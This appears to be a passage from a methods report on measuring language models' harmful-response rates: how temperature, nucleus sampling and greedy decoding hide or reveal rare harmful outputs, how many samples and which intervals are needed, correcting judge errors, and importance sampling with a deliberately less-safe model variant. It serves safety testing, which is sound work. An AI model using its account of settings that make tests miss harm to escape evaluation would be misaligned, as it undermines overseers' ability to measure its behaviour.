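Of the experiments in the table, only the one by Chouldechova and colleagues varied p. They appear to have done so at T = 1, which separates the effect of p from that of temperature. For the larger Llama 2 model, raising p left the single-response rate near 20% but increased the any-of-49 rate. Larsen sampled without a cut, as did Beyer and colleagues, and Dimino and colleagues varied only the temperature.

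The invented mixed test in the last section gave the same pattern, because a low p removed rare harmful answers on some prompts and rare refusals on others. The Llama 2 result is the most direct evidence that nucleus sampling can make a test miss harmful behaviour, but it covers only one family of models from 2023 and two sets of prompts, and the results are shown mainly in charts.

The grid also seems to have changed one setting at a time, so it can't test how p and temperature combine, such as whether a threshold of 0.95 that excludes a harmful opening at T = 1 includes it at T = 1.1. That prediction follows from the arithmetic of the nucleus for any single token. Measuring how often it matters for whole responses would take an experiment that tests several values of p at each of several temperatures, with many responses drawn for each combination.

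All the models in these five studies are open, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. Larsen notes that larger or closed models may be more or less stable. There is no simple way to extrapolate from the finance results to larger models, because sensitivity to temperature also varied among models of the same size. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B changed by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the 32-billion-parameter version. But the rates for Olmo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-32B, which are the same size, rose by 2.5 and 0.6 points.

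## How should a harm rate be estimated, and under which settings?

A harm rate describes the distribution the tester sampled from, so the tester has to choose that distribution before sampling. With many commercial models, the company that runs the model has already made most of that choice.

### What current interfaces allow

Anthropic no longer lets users change the sampling settings on its newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, p or k to a non-default value, according to Anthropic's migration guide. The reference for Anthropic's Ruby library describes the same restriction for every model released after Claude Opus 4.6, at least for p and k. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return the same error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts other values,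 but when a request changes these settings, the model's output may lack the watermark Anthropic uses to mark text as AI-generated, according to a November entry in the notes.

Defaults can change too. Anthropic cut the default p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, according to its *Release Notes* (2025). Suppose that the first token leading to a refusal has a probability of 0.995, and that the only alternative leads to a harmful answer half the time. At T = 1, the per-prompt harm probability q is 0.25% with the old default and 0 with the new one.

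On OpenAI's recent models, whether users can set the temperature depends on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Braintrust, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, advises customers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when the effort is "none", and never to GPT-5 Pro or the older GPT-5 models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message showing that one of those older models accepted only the default temperature of 1.

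GPT-5.6 has a reasoning effort level of "none", according to OpenAI, so its users can presumably still set a temperature. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such level, according to OpenAI's model guide, so their users would have no way to change the temperature. Testers who want to vary the temperature on GPT-5.6 have to turn off its reasoning, which may affect the harm rate more than the temperature does.

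Fixed settings make the deployed distribution easy to sample, because every customer gets the same one. But outside testers can't sample from any other distribution, and they may not know what the settings are. The GPT-5 error message shows the temperature but not p. The company can still use full sampling, and anyone who runs an open model can use any settings.

### Which settings suit which question?

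To estimate how much harm a product causes in use, a tester should use the settings its users get. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend sampling several responses to each prompt under realistic conditions. They object to greedy decoding, which most safety tests used at the time, because chat products don't use it and because repeating a greedy test doesn't reduce the noise in its result.

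A rate measured under deployed settings may not hold once the settings change, as the example with the two defaults shows, and it doesn't apply to other products that run the same model with different settings. If a test at p = 0.99 finds no harmful output, a company planning to run the model at p = 1 has learned little about the answers that the 0.99 cutoff removed.

Full sampling is the better choice for studying what a model can produce, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Developers can use it to compare two versions of a model without the result depending on where top-p cuts off the distribution. However, few users may ever see outputs sampled this way, and with some models many of those outputs are incoherent. Other settings can also give a higher harm rate. In the refusal example from an earlier section, q was 2% under full sampling and 5.4% at T = 1.5.

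When users control the settings, as they do with open models, a tester needs to try many combinations because someone looking for harmful answers can pick the worst one. Each added combination requires more responses and raises the risk of mistaking chance for a dangerous setting. If a model has a harm rate of 2% under all of 49 settings, and a tester draws 100 responses under each, there is a 53% chance that at least one setting will show a rate of 6% or more. The tester can avoid this error by using one batch of responses to find the worst setting and a fresh batch to measure its rate.

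Greedy decoding is useful for checking whether a software update has changed a model's outputs. A developer can run the same few hundred prompts before and after the update, generating only one response per prompt each time, and compare the texts. Apart from rounding effects, any difference comes from the update.

Greedy decoding also isolates the effect of the prompts, because each prompt has a single fixed response. For this reason, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it throughout *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, where they estimated how often randomly generated prompts make a model write far too much or repeat itself. This is a questionable choice for measuring repetition, because greedy decoding itself causes loops, as the GPT-2 experiments showed. Eshra and colleagues do say that their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not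 estimates of what happens in use.

### How many responses are enough?

Suppose that a tester draws n independent responses to a prompt and none is harmful. If the prompt's harm probability is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If q were above the bound, the sample would contain at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time. A hundred harmless responses are therefore consistent with a q of up to 3%, and 10,000 with a q of up to 0.03%. At a million requests a day, 0.03% would mean 300 harmful responses.

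When some responses are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for q. Its lower limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing so many harmful responses or more. Its upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing so few or fewer. For x harmful responses out of n, the limits are

lower = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and upper = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x),

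where B(a; b, c) is the value below which a Beta distribution with parameters b and c has a share a of its probability. The same observed rate can come with very different intervals:

| Harmful responses | Total responses | Observed rate | 95% interval for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

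Angell and colleagues use the middle case as an example, though they misprint its upper limit as 0.018%. Even with 10,000 responses, the upper limit is almost four times the lower one.

When harmful outputs are rare, the relative precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of harmful responses in the sample. The standard error is roughly the rate divided by the square root of that number, so a standard error equal to 20% of the rate requires about 25 harmful responses. If a prompt's harm rate q is 0.01%, getting 25 requires sampling about 250,000 responses to that prompt.

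The interval in the table is for one prompt. A test with many prompts has a second source of uncertainty, because a different set of prompts would give a different average. If N prompts come at random from some larger population and each gets m responses, the variance of the estimated single-response rate is

Var(q)/N + average of q(1 − q)/(N × m),

where Var(q) is the variance of q across prompts. More responses per prompt shrink only the second term. Suppose that a fifth of all prompts always get a harmful answer and the others never do. A test with 100 prompts and 49 responses to each yields 4,900 verdicts, but its standard error is 4 percentage points, the same as with one response per prompt. Treating the verdicts as 4,900 independent trials would give 0.6 points. That smaller figure would be right only if every response had the same 20% chance of being harmful.

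A tester with a fixed budget who wants the single-response rate should therefore use as many prompts as possible. This is hard with public test sets, which Beyer and colleagues say usually have 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Some studies use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 prompts get a harmful answer, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. That interval doesn't account for any differences between the test prompts and real requests.

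The any-of-K rate needs at least K responses per prompt. With m responses, of which h are harmful, an unbiased estimate for one prompt is

1 − C(m − h, K) / C(m, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of K responses that contain at least one harmful response. With one harmful response in 100, the estimate for ten tries is 10%. Putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ gives 9.6%, which is slightly too low on average because the formula bends downwards as q rises.

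### Ten thousand responses per prompt

A 2026 ICML study by Angell and colleagues shows how much a small sample can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without rewording them to defeat the models' safety training. Five post-trained open models each gave one greedy response and 10,000 responses sampled at T = 1 to every prompt, producing more than 15 million samples in total. The benchmark's judge model scored each response on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

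| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy response | Prompts with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, four of the models look almost equally safe. After 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B had given a harmful answer to about four times as many prompts as Olmo-3-7B. The ranking also changed along the way. At smaller sample sizes, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per prompt. (The text of the paper says "Llama-3.2-8B" here, which isn't one of the five models and is probably a slip.)

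The right-hand column is an any-of-10,000 rate, the share of prompts that gave at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples, so it shows how many prompts can lead to harm, not how much harm to expect. Harm rates also depend on the test's prompts and its bar for harm. In the last section's HarmBench experiment, which used other prompts and a lower bar, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful greedy responses to 16% of prompts, ten times the rate here.

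If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 at random, 63% of prompts would have at least one flagged response even if the model always refused. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much of the table such errors can explain. At least one response was flagged for 17.9% of its prompts, so the judge's random false-positive rate on that model could not have been much above one in 50,000. To account for the whole figure for Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate on that model would have had to be about one in 7,400.

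A gap of that size between models is possible. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges, one of them StrongREJECT, on more than five million responses. The difference between the two judges' harm rates varied by up to 24 percentage points across models. But false alarms alone seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, especially since the models that gave harmful greedy responses most often also gave harmful responses most often after repeated sampling.

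### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate h gives

h = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the measured rate is 1.2% and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses. A small uncertainty about the judge's false-positive rate can then double the estimate, because the true rate is about 0.22% if the false-positive rate is 1% and about 0.45% if it is 0.8%.

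Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 of a judge's verdicts by hand for each new method. That can reveal a badly biased judge, but 100 checks are too few to correct the estimated harm rate when harm is rare. Even if the judge flags none of 100 harmless responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule.

When harm is rare, reading every flagged response is more practical because there are few of them. If a judge flags 10 responses out of 10,000, a person can check all 10 in minutes. This removes false alarms but doesn't find harmful responses that the judge missed, so the estimated rate is more likely to be too low than too high. The tester can also read a random sample of the unflagged responses to look for missed cases.

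### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt takes too much compute for routine use. Importance sampling can reduce the number needed by drawing from a distribution in which harmful responses are more common, then correcting the estimate for this difference. Angell and colleagues draw from a modified, less safe version of the model.

Let Q(x) be the probability of response x from the model under test, called the target, and let G(x) be its probability from the modified version. As before, J(x) is 1 if the judge counts the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability doesn't change if we multiply and divide each term by G(x):

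q = Σ Q(x) × J(x) = Σ G(x) × [Q(x)/G(x)] × J(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from G, so a tester can estimate it from m such draws:

estimate of q = (1/m) Σ [Q(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ)] × J(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the m responses.

The ratio in square brackets is the weight. A harmful response that is 5,000 times as likely under G as under Q gets a weight of 1/5,000.

Suppose the target gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.01%, the modified version gives it 50%, and half of the compliant answers from either are harmful. The true q is then 0.005%. A sample of 1,000 responses from the target would most likely contain no harmful ones. A sample of 1,000 from the modified version would contain about 250, each with a weight of 0.0002, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.005%, with a standard error of about 5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need nearly seven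 million responses to match that precision.

The saving in practice was much smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. Weights vary widely between real responses, and a few large ones can dominate the average. The method also did well on 20 prompts designed to invite flattery and 20 designed to invite made-up facts, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rarest.

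The comparison with direct sampling can't show whether the method is accurate at very low probabilities. At a q of 0.01%, 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful response on average, and the interval for a single harmful response runs from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful responses, where a tester would most need another method. On those prompts, an estimate could be far too low if the modified version rarely writes the kind of harmful answer the target would write.

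Outside testers can't use the method on most commercial models, because it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering. They show how the formula could extend to reasoning and longer conversations, but haven't tested these extensions.

### When the target is truncated

Importance sampling requires G to give some probability to every harmful response the target can produce, because weighting cannot make up for responses that never appear. G can miss other responses, since they add zero to the estimate. This requirement is very important for nucleus sampling. Angell and colleagues can guarantee that it holds by giving the target's own probabilities some weight at every step when they sample from the modified version.

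Truncating the modified version's distribution can break the condition. Suppose that the target, under full sampling, has two compliant openings that always lead to harm, each with a probability of 0.5%, so q is 1%. The modified version gives them probabilities of 96% and 2%. If the tester samples from it with p = 0.95, the second opening never appears, and the estimate settles at 0.5%. More samples make the estimate more stable but no more accurate, and the tester can't detect the problem from the data. Using the same p for both models doesn't help, because each model's nucleus depends on its own probabilities and can exclude different tokens.

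If the target runs with nucleus sampling, the weights must use its decoded distribution Q, not the model distribution P. In the refusal example with p = 0.95, the true q is 0, but weights computed from P would give 2%, the rate under full sampling. vLLM's default log-probabilities describe P, so this mistake is easy to make.

Weights based on P are instead too small for a response that stays inside the nucleus at every step. In the earlier 100-token example, they are too small by a factor of about 4,200.

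A tester can avoid both problems by sampling from the modified version without truncation and giving zero weight to any response containing a token outside the target's nucleus at that step. This can waste samples when responses are long, because most may contain such a token. The target's own full distribution can also serve as G, so one batch from full sampling can provide estimates for several values of p. A truncated batch can't provide estimates for full sampling, because it breaks the condition.

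### From test prompts to real use

Even an exact q for every test prompt would not show how a model behaves with the public, because people phrase the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of their prompts 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. Some rewordings changed the estimated harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one prompt to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. The lower estimate is too small to take literally because it rests on about 1,000 weighted samples, but the higher one is large enough to check by direct sampling. When the researchers directly sampled responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful ones did appear sooner.

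With estimates for many prompts, a tester can forecast the worst case among prompts that nobody has tried. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, then among N new prompts of the same kind,

chance that at least one has q above τ = 1 − F(τ)ᴺ.

If 1% of test prompts have a q above 10%, a set of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded prompts to accurately forecast the worst case among the other 70%. However, they split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up on both sides. That makes the task easier than forecasting the worst case among entirely new requests.

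The forecast builds on work by Jones and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic who used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. According to Angell and colleagues, the Jones method assumes that the tester can sample from the distribution of prompts the model will receive in use. It also needs a harm probability for each test prompt. Sampling enough responses would have taken too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used a stand-in, the probability that the model assigns to one fixed, hand-written harmful text.

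The probability of one harmful text is usually far below q, because the model could write a harmful answer in many other ways. It can still rank prompts correctly if it rises and falls with q. But under nucleus sampling, the text's probability is zero if even one of its tokens lies outside the nucleus at that step, however likely other harmful answers may be. Using the model's raw probabilities avoids this problem, but the result describes full sampling instead of the deployed settings.

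Williams and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took a more direct approach, called deployment simulation. According to Eshra and colleagues, it estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use, and it loses precision when the behaviour is very rare. By the 3/n rule, a million simulated conversations without a harmful response would leave an upper bound of three in a million, or 3,000 harmful responses a day for a service that handles a billion requests a day. Realistic conversations address the problem of unrepresentative prompts, but the measured rate applies to users only if the simulated responses are also generated with the deployed settings.

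Eshra and colleagues estimate the rates of rarer events by splitting each event into steps. If 10% of prompts produce a response above some length, 10% of those produce one above a greater length, and 10% of those exceed a greater length still, the last group makes up 0.1% of all prompts. At each step, the program generates new prompts similar to the ones that passed, so it doesn't have to sample at random until a one-in-a-thousand event occurs. The researchers needed as few as 200 responses per estimate and applied the method to ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method works without access to the weights, but it requires a score that rises gradually towards the bad outcome, as length does, so a judge that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" isn't enough.

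### What a report should state

Many published studies don't make clear which rate they computed, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation too. The table lists the details a reader needs, with entries for a hypothetical test.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, tested 3–5 November 2026 |
| Temperature, p and k | T = 1, p = 0.95, k off; temperature applied before the cut |
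| Software and other settings | vLLM with its version number, no system prompt, limit of 1,000 tokens |
| Prompts | 500, with their source and how the testers chose them |
| Responses per prompt | 100, each with a different seed |
| Aggregation and result | Single-response rate 0.8%; any-of-100 rate 12% |
| 95% interval across prompts | 0.5% to 1.1%; 9% to 15% |
| Judge | Model, instructions and cut-off score, with error rates from a check by hand |

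If a provider fixes the settings and doesn't disclose them, the report should say so and give the test dates, in case the defaults change. For a greedy test, the report should state that each prompt got one response, and it should not give an any-of-K rate.

The software row matters because small differences in set-up can change the result. In a red-teaming test on Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues compared five reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as numerical precision and the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response ranged from 71% to 85%.

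Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model in a comparison. Testers should do the same for each setting in a sweep.

Testers should also keep the prompt, settings, seed and verdict for every response. Other researchers can then compute a different rate, apply a stricter definition of harm or correct for the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues had to generate new responses for their study of decoding settings because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyze.
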